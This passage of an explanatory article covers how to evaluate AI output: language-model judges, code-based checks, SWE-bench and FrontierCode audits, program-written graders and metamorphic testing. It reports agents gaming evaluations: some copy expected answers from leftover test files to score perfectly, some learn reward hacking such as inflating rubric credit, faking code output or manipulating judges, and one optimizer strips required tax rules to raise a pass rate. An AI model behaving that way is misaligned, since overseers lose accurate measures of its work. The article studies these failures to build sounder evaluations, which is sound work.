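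A constant rating of 3 can have a lower average error than a judge's ratings because it is never more than two points off. If experts give two packages 2 and 4 and a generous judge gives them 4 and 5, the judge's average error is 1.5, while a constant 3 has an average error of 1. But a constant rating doesn't show which package is better, and its κ is 0, the same as for the judge that passes every reply. Checking κ, or stopping the program at an unreadable answer, would have exposed the failure.

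In another failure, the judge graded correctly, but the agents had copied the answers. The agents were reviewing contracts, and earlier test results were still in their working folder, so they looked up the expected answer for the current case. They scored 47 out of 47. When Wahi deleted the files and took away the agents' tools, the same agent scored 68.1%. On six suites, the cheating runs all scored 100%, while the clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The clean scores may be slightly low, because some agents without tools timed out trying to open a reference file their prompt told them to read.

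The case about the full stop revealed the cheating, since no agent would produce that answer from an honest reading of the contract. Wahi now puts one impossible case in a suite so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

A wrong label did more lasting damage. The program that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked a clause as compliant if it didn't find a particular string, so it marked an agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse. Similarly, if the shop's reference answer still gave an outdated 60 days, an optimizer would rewrite the bot to say "60 days".

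### Why a mechanical rejection outranks the judge

Wahi's later system tests every proposed change to a prompt in stages. If S is the current prompt and p the proposed change, the rule is:

apply p only if M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1

keep p only if R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M is 1 if the change passes all the mechanical checks. These are rules in code that allow at most one new example and normally two edited instructions, reject added text that tells the agent to open files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still asks for the same output format. T is 1 if a judge approves the change after reading it. This judge, which Wahi calls the Teacher, looks for problems that code can't detect, such as a rule that fits only one test case. R is the pass rate on the cases used for tuning. If R falls after the change, the program restores the old prompt.

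The Teacher can't overrule a mechanical rejection. It reads text that another model wrote to win its approval. The optimizer sees the objections after each refusal and gets up to three attempts in all, so it can learn what this particular Teacher accepts. A limit on the number of edits applies however persuasive the change is. A wrong approval can damage the agent, while a wrong rejection usually just means one more attempt.

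Wahi's records support this caution about the Teacher. In about fifty rounds of tuning, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that had passed the mechanical checks and won the Teacher's approval but then lowered the pass rate, in one suite from 88.9% to 33.3%. (One of the other seven is the placeholder rubric, which by Wahi's own account a person caught.)

However, removing the tax rules or adding terms the judge scores highly raises the measured pass rate without necessarily breaking a mechanical limit, so under the rule only the Teacher could block either change. In the two suites with free-form answers, which have 147 cases between them, a judge also determines the pass rate, so the rule's only evidence that an agent has improved is still a model's judgment.

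Cases kept out of the tuning can reveal some of this, but most of Wahi's suites have fewer than 20 cases in total. The best evidence comes from the largest suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers a coincidence unlikely, but 10.5 points is only two held-out cases. Held-out cases also can't expose a labelling error they share with the tuning cases.

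### Rewriting the rubric and fixing the output order

Wahi also tried to improve the judge, using the 54 code packages. With the original rubric, the judge's ratings exactly matched the reference on 46.3% of the packages. Over the next four rounds, Wahi tightened the definitions, capped the score for known kinds of defect and told the judge to verify its reasoning step by step. Agreement stayed between 42.6% and 46.3%. In the sixth round, Wahi kept the rubric unchanged and required the judge to write its reasons before its score. Agreement rose to 51.9%, and the mean absolute error fell from 0.72 to 0.57.

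Language models write from beginning to end, so a score that comes first can't draw on the explanation that follows it. Wahi concludes that a fixed output order works better than advice because the judge can't ignore it.

The evidence for this is weak. The 9.3-point gain is relative to the fifth round, the worst of the six. Compared with the original prompt, the gain is 5.6 points, or three packages out of 54. The figures come from single runs, and repeating an unchanged suite could change a result by about one case. Engineers rated only 15 of the packages. A model tuned to match those engineers labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement is between two models. Asking for reasons first takes little effort and is still sensible, but the prompt templates that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023 already do this, so many developers would gain nothing from the change.

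Tuning a judge on a small set of labels can also make it look better than it is. One version of the judge's prompt matched 80% of the labels on the 15 packages used to tune it, but only 51.9% on all 54. If those 15 are part of the 54, it matched about 41% of the rest. Some of the drop may come from the labels made by a model.

Wahi is the only author, and all the agents and judges belong to one unnamed family of models. The systems are private, so nobody else can repeat the work. The report shows that these failures can happen in real use, but it can't show how common they are. It also doesn't compare the acceptance rule with a simpler one.

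### Judges as training rewards

Developers can also use a judge's scores to retrain the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge scores them, and the training program makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this process hundreds of times gives the model many chances to produce answers that the judge overrates.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a small Qwen model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and a judge decided which of its criteria an answer met. Three stronger models checked the same answers without influencing the training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two judges tested, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%.

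Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit. At the first check, all three panel members rejected 39% of these credits, and the share later reached 65%. The judge's score kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the panel rejected only 15–21% of new medical credits, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score rose until the end.

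Even the stronger judge did not make the answers better overall. When the panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but much longer and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The panel's models may have biases of their own, but their change of preference shows how much the result depended on what the rubric left out.

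Maths problems have known answers, so a model's true accuracy can be compared with its judge's verdicts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a Qwen model on school maths problems, using the model itself as the judge and rewarding answers it considered correct. True accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as in training with the real answers. When training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the verdicts of four judges did not prevent this, but giving the judge the correct answer on 1% of the problems largely did. A judge can therefore provide a useful reward for a while, but a developer needs some known answers to tell when the reward is no longer useful.

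A judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to how much harm its errors will do. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums and added deliberate errors to a perfect grader. Moderate random errors only slowed the learning. Passing every answer that contained a certain word did more harm, and the effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models added the word and still did most sums correctly, though they stopped improving too early. With "python", they wrote imitation code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

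Wrongly failing correct answers did little harm in that study because the models could give the same answer in another form. The harm can be greater when they can't. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A strict judge rejected 11 of the model's 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When the model was then asked about former states that had not come up in training, it refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known before. It still named nearly all the present-day capitals it knew. In a related test, changing only those 12 verdicts from pass to fail raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the problem.

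Models trained against a judge can learn to manipulate it instead of answering the question. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that such answers also scored highly with stronger judges not used in training.

Training against a judge sometimes works. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a small model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could calculate which facts had decided each case, so they could measure the true quality of every explanation. One grader checked whether the explanation cited enough facts but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything, and the grader's score reached 0.94 while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. When a Claude Haiku judge identified the cited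 facts instead, true quality rose to 0.87, the same as with a perfect grader.

The researchers also tested how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 9% for the judge and about 21% for the grader that ignored irrelevant facts, though they were tested on different sets of cases. The test doesn't involve the model being trained, so a developer who has pairs of answers whose true order is known can run it on a judge before using that judge as a reward. The pairs should include the kinds of bad answer that training might produce, such as padded ones. However, the harmless result for the judge comes from a single training run.

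## Replacing the judge with checks written in code

A deterministic check is a rule in code that always gives the same verdict on the same output. It costs almost nothing to run, needs no vendor, and isn't affected by a reply's confident tone. Wahi's prompt-tuning system lets such checks overrule its judge. But these checks cover only what somebody managed to write as a rule, and the rule can be wrong.

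### Format, instructions and exact answers

The weakest checks test only whether a reply is in a form the next program can read. Many programs exchange data as JSON, a text format with named fields, and a schema lists which fields a message must have and what kind of value each can hold. If the shop's bot has to return a decision and a number of days, a schema check fails a reply that leaves out the decision or writes "thirty" where a number belongs. It passes a reply with 60 in the "days" field even if 60 is wrong, because it checks only that the value is a number.

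Code can also verify many instructions about the wording of a text. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts with 25 types of such instructions, including word counts and required keywords, according to *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). Researchers usually report two scores, the share of individual instructions followed and the share of prompts with every instruction followed. A reply that keeps to a word limit but omits a required keyword gets one out of two on the first score and zero on the second. Neither score measures the quality of the text, so a reply that repeats "jacket" fifty times satisfies an instruction to write fifty words about a jacket.

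IFBench, the 2025 successor to IFEval, has 58 types of instruction. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced it, found that most models overfit to a small set of instructions and struggle with unfamiliar ones. A high IFEval score may therefore reflect practice with its 25 types of instruction more than a general ability to follow instructions. The paper also acknowledges that many real requests can't be checked with code and that its own instructions can seem contrived. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) notes that FollowBench, which also tests style and content, uses a strong model as the grader.

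When a question has one correct answer, code can compare the model's answer with it. Unlike a format check, this tests whether the answer is correct, but it can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. It also needs rules for equivalent forms, or it will fail "1/2" when the key has "0.5". If the questions have been online for long, a model may have memorised the answers. The benchmark LiveBench addresses this by regularly adding new questions, and it needs no judge because their answers are objectively correct. Somebody has to keep supplying new questions that each have a single answer.

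The shop can produce new questions more easily by having the test program pick a random delivery date, prompt the bot for the last day to return the item, and calculate the correct date from the 30-day rule.

### Running the code and inspecting the result

A unit test runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, grades AI-written repairs to software this way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each problem is an issue that developers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that failed before the developers' fix, without breaking tests that passed.

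Passing tests shows that code behaves as expected on the tested inputs, but not that it works on other inputs or has qualities such as readability. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR reports that maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that had passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. The figure is therefore better evidence of how far the tests fall short of the maintainers' standards than of what agents can achieve.

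For agents that act through software, code can inspect the final state of the system. For example, after a shop's support bot handles a refund request, a test program can read the order database and pass the bot if there is exactly one refund of the right amount and no other order has changed. If the bot replies "Done, you'll have the money within five days" but there is no refund, it fails. On the desktop tasks in *OpenComputer*, such a program agreed with people more often than the language model judge did.

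Final-state checks can be demanding. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), an article by the coding company Cognition about its own benchmark, gives an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The agent has to build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. A hidden program compares the replacement's results with those of NetworkX, then checks that it runs at least 5,000 times as fast. Neither check measures how maintainable the code is.

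The final state also does not show how the agent reached it. A bot that issues a refund before verifying the customer's identity leaves the same database as one that verifies it first. The shop can catch this by adding a check on the log of the bot's actions.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes both the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones. It rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive the rest of the argument is. The grader also has to reject proofs that add assumptions or use Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step. With these precautions, a pass gives the strongest guarantee of any automated check, and nobody has to read the proof.

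The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. If a statement's assumptions contradict one another, the checker will accept a proof of any conclusion. Suppose the shop proves that its refund program accepts every return within 30 days of the "start date". If the formal statement defines the start date as the day of the order, the proof is valid, but the program may still reject returns made within 30 days of delivery.

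A proof checker can't detect this kind of error, because the intention isn't part of its input. A person has to compare the formal statement with the policy. If a model does this instead, the test again depends on a model's judgment, though only about a statement that may be a few lines long.

### Where a check gets its authority

A line of test code might require the bot's return window to equal 30. The developer may have taken the number from the policy or copied it from the bot's answer, or a model may have written the test and supplied 30 because many shops allow 30 days. The three tests look identical and give identical verdicts until one of these sources is wrong. If the bot was wrongly saying 60 when the developer copied its answer, the test requires 60, so it passes the error every week and fails the bot once someone corrects it.

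Mughal and Bilal sorted the tests in the 83 studies they reviewed by the authority used to decide what counts as correct. In 35 studies, it was a specification, usually ordinary prose such as comments and documentation. In 17, it was the existing code or its tests, which can reveal later changes but not existing bugs. In another 17, it was only what the model had learned in training. The remaining 14 used criteria supplied by a person (7), a second program (5) or an earlier version (2).

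Terminal-Bench's comparison with NetworkX is an example of checking against a second program. Such a comparison is more useful when the two programs are independent. Several programs written by the same model may agree because they share a mistake, so Mughal and Bilal rank them below a separately developed reference.

In 65 of the 83 studies, the model wrote a check or an expected result that something else applied, and it was the judge in only 16. Replacing a judge with code can therefore mean relying on the model's judgment to write the test instead of to grade the replies. This is still an improvement, because a developer can read the test once, compare it with the policy and correct it, whereas a judge makes a new judgment on every reply.

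### A model that writes the grader

Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala (2025), in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the same idea to open-ended answers. In their system, PAJAMA (Program-As-a-Judge for Automated Model Assessment), a model writes a set of grading programs once, and the programs then compare answers without it. The fuller version that Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, describe has five steps:

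1. Claude Opus 4.6 gets one of ten rubrics, such as relevance or logical coherence, and ten labelled examples. It writes a Python function that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. The researchers collect 80 programs and filter out near-copies.
2. Each program scores both answers in a pair, and the system rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. If d is the first score minus the second, the program votes for the first answer when d > τ, for the second when d < −τ, and otherwise abstains. The threshold τ is the value that made the program most accurate on a set of up to 500 labelled pairs.
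3. The system drops programs that were right less than half the time on those pairs and keeps the best of the rest, between 8 and 21 per dataset.
4. A statistical model estimates each program's accuracy from its pattern of agreement with the others, and weights its votes accordingly.
5. If the result is too uncertain, the system can send the pair to an ordinary judge.

One program scores logical coherence by measuring how much the vocabulary changes from one part of an answer to the next, and by deducting points for contradictions and cut-off endings. The model set the weight of each feature.

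The cost depends on the number of programs, not the number of answers they grade. In 2025, GPT-4o wrote 52 programs for about 5 cents, while having it judge roughly 60,000 pairs would have cost an estimated $184. The 80 programs from 2026 cost $7.21, compared with $364 for GPT-4's verdicts on 20,000 pairs. Those 80 programs compared 439 pairs per second on a desktop processor, while OLMo-2-13B, a freely downloadable judge of similar accuracy, compared about nine per second on a graphics card.

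Across five datasets, the programs matched the labels on 78.1% of pairs, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 and 87.7% for GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues call GPT-5 the strongest commercial judge and put the gap at under 8 points, but GPT-4.1 scored higher in their own table, which makes the gap nearly 10. GPT-4 had labelled two of the datasets, which contain 57% of the test pairs, so much of the 78.1% is agreement with another model. On the two datasets with only human labels, the programs reached 70.4% and 72.2%, and GPT-4.1 reached 79.9% and 75.6%.

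To measure consistency, the researchers swapped the order of two answers or altered one of them, for instance by adding formatting or invented references. In the 2025 version, the programs kept their verdict in 64.2% of cases on average, compared with 48.4% for the judge Qwen2.5-14B. The altered answers won 20.3% of the time with the programs and 44.0% with the judge. Each program scores the two answers separately, so a swap should never change its verdict, but swaps changed the combined verdict in 14% of cases. The likely cause is ties, which the 2025 formula counts as votes for the second answer. In the 2026 version, programs abstain on ties, and swaps no longer change the combined verdict.

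In the later bias results, the programs changed their verdict in 12.1% of cases on average, less often than any of the nine judges in the test, but only because they scored zero on swaps. Across the other four kinds of change, they averaged 15.1%, compared with 9.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. Added formatting changed 23.1% of their verdicts, more than for any of the nine judges, probably because one of the ten rubrics contains an instruction for the model to reward lists and headings. The figure fell to 13.7% when a coding agent removed the bonuses for lists and similar features from the programs, a more direct edit than anyone can make to a judge's formatting preferences.

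The programs still depend on the model's judgment, because the model chose their features and weights. In two datasets, GPT-4 also supplied the labels used to select the programs. The dependence is more direct when uncertain pairs are sent to a model acting as a judge. Sending about a third of pairs to OLMo-2-7B, a weak judge, gave 80.0% accuracy, better than the programs or that judge alone. Gemma 3 12B, a stronger judge, scored 87.4% alone, and every mixture of it with the programs was less accurate.

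A more serious limit for the shop is that the programs receive only the question and the reply. Without the policy, a rubric that rewards specific details scores "60 days" as highly as "30 days". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits answers that can be assessed fairly directly and may fail on complex reasoning. PAJAMA removes the bill for each verdict and the risk that a vendor changes the judge, but its verdicts still depend on a model's criteria for a good answer. Those criteria are also easy to exploit. Some of the 2025 programs counted words such as "therefore" as a sign of good structure, so a bot tuned against those programs could raise its score by using such words more often.

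### Tests that reject correct solutions

Checks written in code can also be wrong in ways that a human reader would notice at once. Mughal and Bilal found 38 studies that reported tests too weak to catch the faults they were meant to detect, and 11 that reported tests so strict they rejected correct behaviour. They caution that these counts may not reflect how often each problem occurs. Only 13 studies had deliberately planted faults to see whether their tests caught them.

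OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how common overly strict tests can be, even after careful review. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from 500 SWE-bench problems, after three experts had reviewed each candidate to weed out unfair tests. In February 2026, it published a second review, of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

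In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they enforced details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name failed before any test ran. In a further 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three, so models that fixed only the described bug failed. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

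The 59.4% applies to problems that OpenAI chose because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, though the 362 unaudited problems may include more faulty ones. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so faulty problems may have accounted for most of the apparent room for improvement.

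Narrow tests also reward memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

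OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that about 30% of its tasks were flawed too (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, in which 15–24% of the cases were judged unsolvable.

A deterministic check repeats its mistakes exactly, so running it again won't reveal them. The test that demanded "get_annotation", for example, would have perfect test-retest reliability. Once somebody finds a mistake, though, they can fix it permanently, which is rarely possible with a judge. The shop can look for mistakes by running its checks on replies whose grades it already knows. These should include correct replies in unusual wording and wrong ones such as "We used to allow 30 days, but now you have 60".

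### How FrontierCode combines code and a judge

Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI-written change. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the grading methods:

| What the method checks | How it works | Does it use a model? |
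|---|---|---|
| Whether the change works | Hidden tests have to pass | No |
| Whether it works, in complex tasks | A model adapts the tests or the application to the solution's names and wording, and then the tests have to pass | Yes, before the tests run |
| Build, style rules and existing functions | A command has to finish without an error | No |
| Whether the agent's own tests are meaningful | They have to fail on the original, faulty code | No |
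| Whether the change stays within its scope | Limits on which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a check of where the changes are | Sometimes |
| Code quality | A model compares the change with written instructions, and its score has to reach a threshold | Yes |

One remedy for the "get_annotation" problem is to have a model adapt the tests. If a solution uses another name, the model changes the name in the test, which then runs as ordinary code. The risk is that the model also adapts a test to a real mistake. Checking that the agent's own tests fail on the faulty code needs no model, but a test that always fails would satisfy this check too, so the grader also has to check that the tests pass on the repaired code.

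Some criteria are blockers, which means that a solution scores zero if it fails any of them. In one task, the agent had to create a helper function for warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same as if every line had gone through the helper, so a test of the program's behaviour can't detect the difference. But this code will break if someone later changes where the helper sends its messages, and the maintainer had made correct use of the helper a blocker. If a model grades a criterion like this, as the table suggests for code quality, its judgment can reduce a working solution's score to zero.

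Version 2.0, from October 2026, keeps most of this method and has 43% more blocking criteria. Some criteria test thoroughness, for instance by requiring the agent to fix a bug everywhere it occurs even when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on version 1.1. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition also changed the reference solution from the one the project had accepted, often because reviewers had found subtle errors, so code that maintainers have merged is not a safe answer key either.

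FrontierCode still depends on a judge for the qualities that tests can't measure. No maintainer reads the submissions, so a score shows how well a change meets criteria that maintainers wrote in advance. Each task's author tests the criteria by trying to write a wrong solution that passes and a valid one that fails. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but they describe these as false positives in one place and as all misclassifications in another. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

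### Ten requirements for the support bot

The shop can sort its own rubric in the same way:

| Requirement | What code can check | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reply has the fields the website needs | Schema | Nothing |
| 2. It has at most 120 words | Word count | Nothing |
| 3. It links to the current returns page | Compare the address with the shop's own | Nothing |
| 4. The customer got the right refund, once | Order database | Nothing |
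| 5. The bot verified the customer before opening the order | Log of actions | Nothing |
| 6. The reply gives the 30-day window | Compare a "days" field with the policy | Whether the sentence matches the field |
| 7. It reveals nothing about other customers | Search for their names, addresses and order numbers | Details that identify someone indirectly |
| 8. The policy supports everything the reply says about returns | Very little | A judge with the policy text |
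| 9. The reply answers the customer's actual question | Very little | A judge or a person |
| 10. The tone suits an upset customer | A list of banned phrases | A judge or a person |

Code can fully check five of the ten requirements and partly check two more. If the shop uses a separate judge call for each requirement, as Anthropic advises, grading 1,000 replies on all ten takes 10,000 calls. Using code for those checks reduces this to at most 5,000, and fewer if the shop doesn't send the judge replies that fail a code check.

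Requirement 6 is only partly checked, because the bot could put 30 in the field and write "60 days" in the sentence the customer reads. The shop could prevent this by having its software insert the number from the policy into a fixed sentence, but that would make the replies more rigid.

The requirements left to the judge are the hardest to grade. If a judge agreed with staff on 90% of all verdicts, much of that agreement may have come from word counts and links, so the shop has to measure agreement again on requirements 6 to 10 alone. For example, if the judge agreed with staff on 99% of the verdicts for the first five requirements, it agreed on only 81% for the other five.

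## Testing without an answer key by comparing related outputs

The shop's test program can check a return deadline because it contains the 30-day rule. A tester who doesn't know the rule can still ask the bot for the last day to return a jacket delivered on 3 March, then ask again with delivery on 10 March. Whatever the return window is, the second deadline should fall seven days after the first. If it doesn't, at least one of the answers is wrong.

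This method is called metamorphic testing. The first question is the source input. The tester applies a transformation to it, here moving the delivery date by a week, to get a follow-up input. A metamorphic relation states what must hold between the two outputs, whatever the correct output is. If f is the evaluated model and x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, the relation has the form:

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

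If the inputs satisfy R_in but the outputs do not satisfy R_out, the test fails. The relation is the test oracle, so nobody has to supply a correct answer.

Most relations for language tasks require the two outputs to be the same. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, gives the example of a classifier that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. The source input is "The movie is good" and the follow-up is "The movie is excellent". If the classifier answers "positive" and then "neutral", the test has found an error even though nobody labelled either sentence. The relation would be wrong for a classifier that gives scores from 1 to 10, because "excellent" should score higher than "good".

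*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example from question answering. The researchers gave GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form, telling it to use only that sentence and to write "unknown" if it couldn't answer. It answered "unknown", which was right because the sentence doesn't say that glaciers form cirques. When the program added random spaces to the input, which shouldn't change the answer, the model answered "cirque". The test exposed the contradiction without anyone needing to know the geology, but it couldn't show which answer was wrong. The paper also says that glaciers don't form cirques, which is false, but the test didn't rely on that claim.

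### What 561,000 tests found

For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), Cho, Ruberto and Terragni searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks. Their tool, LLMORPH, applies 36 of them to four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relationship between two people or things in a text. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, a freely downloadable model.

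On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. The rate ran from 12% for question answering to 32% for naming relationships, and from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. For single relations it ran from 0% to 80%. The test questions came from datasets with answer keys, so the researchers could also compare each result with the correctness of the first answer:

| | First answer correct | First answer wrong |
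|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The first answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the relation exposed roughly a quarter of those errors (10% of all tests). In question answering, it exposed about one in eight. These figures are for one transformation at a time, so trying several on the same question should expose more. In another 11% of tests, the first answer was correct but the relation failed, either because the model got the follow-up wrong or because the test raised a false alarm.

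The researchers read 967 of the reported failures (they also give the number as 937) and judged 62% to be real errors and 38% false alarms. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task. Because the sample included up to three failures from every combination of model, task and relation, the share of false alarms among all reported failures may be higher or lower.

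The most common cause was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. A program that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model can reasonably fail to understand. Hermes 2 produced the transformations, such as paraphrasing, for 21 of the 36 relations, so those tests' inputs depended on a model.

Comparing free-text answers caused other false alarms. LLMORPH uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are, and normally treats them as equivalent if the score is above 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because this comparison didn't match "unknown" with another way of saying it. The task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another had no such errors, because the model being tested can give only three answers and code can compare them exactly.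 A tester could have a judge compare free-text answers instead. The test would then depend on a model's opinion again, but only about whether two answers mean the same thing.

Rerunning a failed test doesn't reliably separate real errors from false alarms. The researchers ran every failed test nine more times. Among the failures they had classified by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by bad transformations appeared in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real errors.

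### Where the relations come from

Testers have traditionally worked out relations from their own knowledge of a system. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes newer methods in which a language model proposes relations after reading manuals, requirements, tax law or source code. Researchers also extract relations from tests developers have already written, such as a check that bolding text doesn't change its wording. In one case, a model proposed relations for a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, checked them itself and revised them after expert feedback. It found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

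Many proposed relations are wrong. The survey gives no overall error rate, but it reports that "a large portion" of ChatGPT's proposals for nine systems were vague, unjustifiable or incorrect. A later study of 37 systems, using models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, found a "non-negligible number" of plausible but incorrect proposals. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to check each relation, because a wrong one can raise the same false alarm on thousands of inputs.

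A relation can seem valid but fail on some inputs. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test based on the assumption that adding spaces to the end of a file in YAML, a text format often used for settings, wouldn't change its content. In some blocks of text those spaces are part of the content, so the test reported a bug that didn't exist. When the researchers had ChatGPT repair the test, it mostly fixed cases like the examples they had supplied, and other false alarms remained.

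Mathematics can remove this uncertainty in a few fields. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls optimization a rare field with an inexhaustible supply of provably valid relations. Formal logic also has relations that a program can verify. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that rewrites logic problems into equivalent ones, for instance by adding a double negation, and uses a theorem prover to check the rewriting rules. A language model then puts the changed statements into words, and this step can still introduce a mistake.

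### How much agreement shows about correctness

Zhou and colleagues used 3,091 pairs of equivalent problems to test six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each problem gives some premises and a conclusion, which the model has to label true, false or unknown. Each model gave contradictory answers on 20.8% to 29.4% of the pairs.

The published results also show how often a model gave the same wrong answer twice. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on both problems in 61.0% of pairs and contradicted itself in 20.8%, so it was consistently wrong in the remaining 18.2%. Its first answer was right in 73.5% of all pairs, and in 77% of the pairs where its second answer agreed. Across the six models, agreement raised the chance that the first answer was right by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

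A lower contradiction rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is right more often. OpenAI's o4-mini contradicted itself on 22.1% of pairs and DeepSeek Reasoner on 29.4%, but they got both problems right about equally often (56.2% and 56.7%). o4-mini contradicted itself less because it repeated its wrong answers more.

Asking the same question many times has the same weakness. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 16 of its answers to a question. They tested a detector that treats variation between answers as a sign of error. It rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one 82–92% of the time for errors that varied, but only 36–54% of the time for repeated errors. Guessing would give 50%. The poor result on repeated errors follows almost by definition, since they have no variation to detect.

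Larger models made far fewer errors that varied across related outputs, but about as many repeated ones, so this method misses a larger share of their errors. Comparing different models can expose some of the repeated errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

The shop's bot would pass the delivery-date test if it always allowed 60 days for returns, because every deadline would move by the right amount. The test can find errors in the bot's date arithmetic, but the shop still has to check the return window against its policy.

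### Relations fitted to a judge's task

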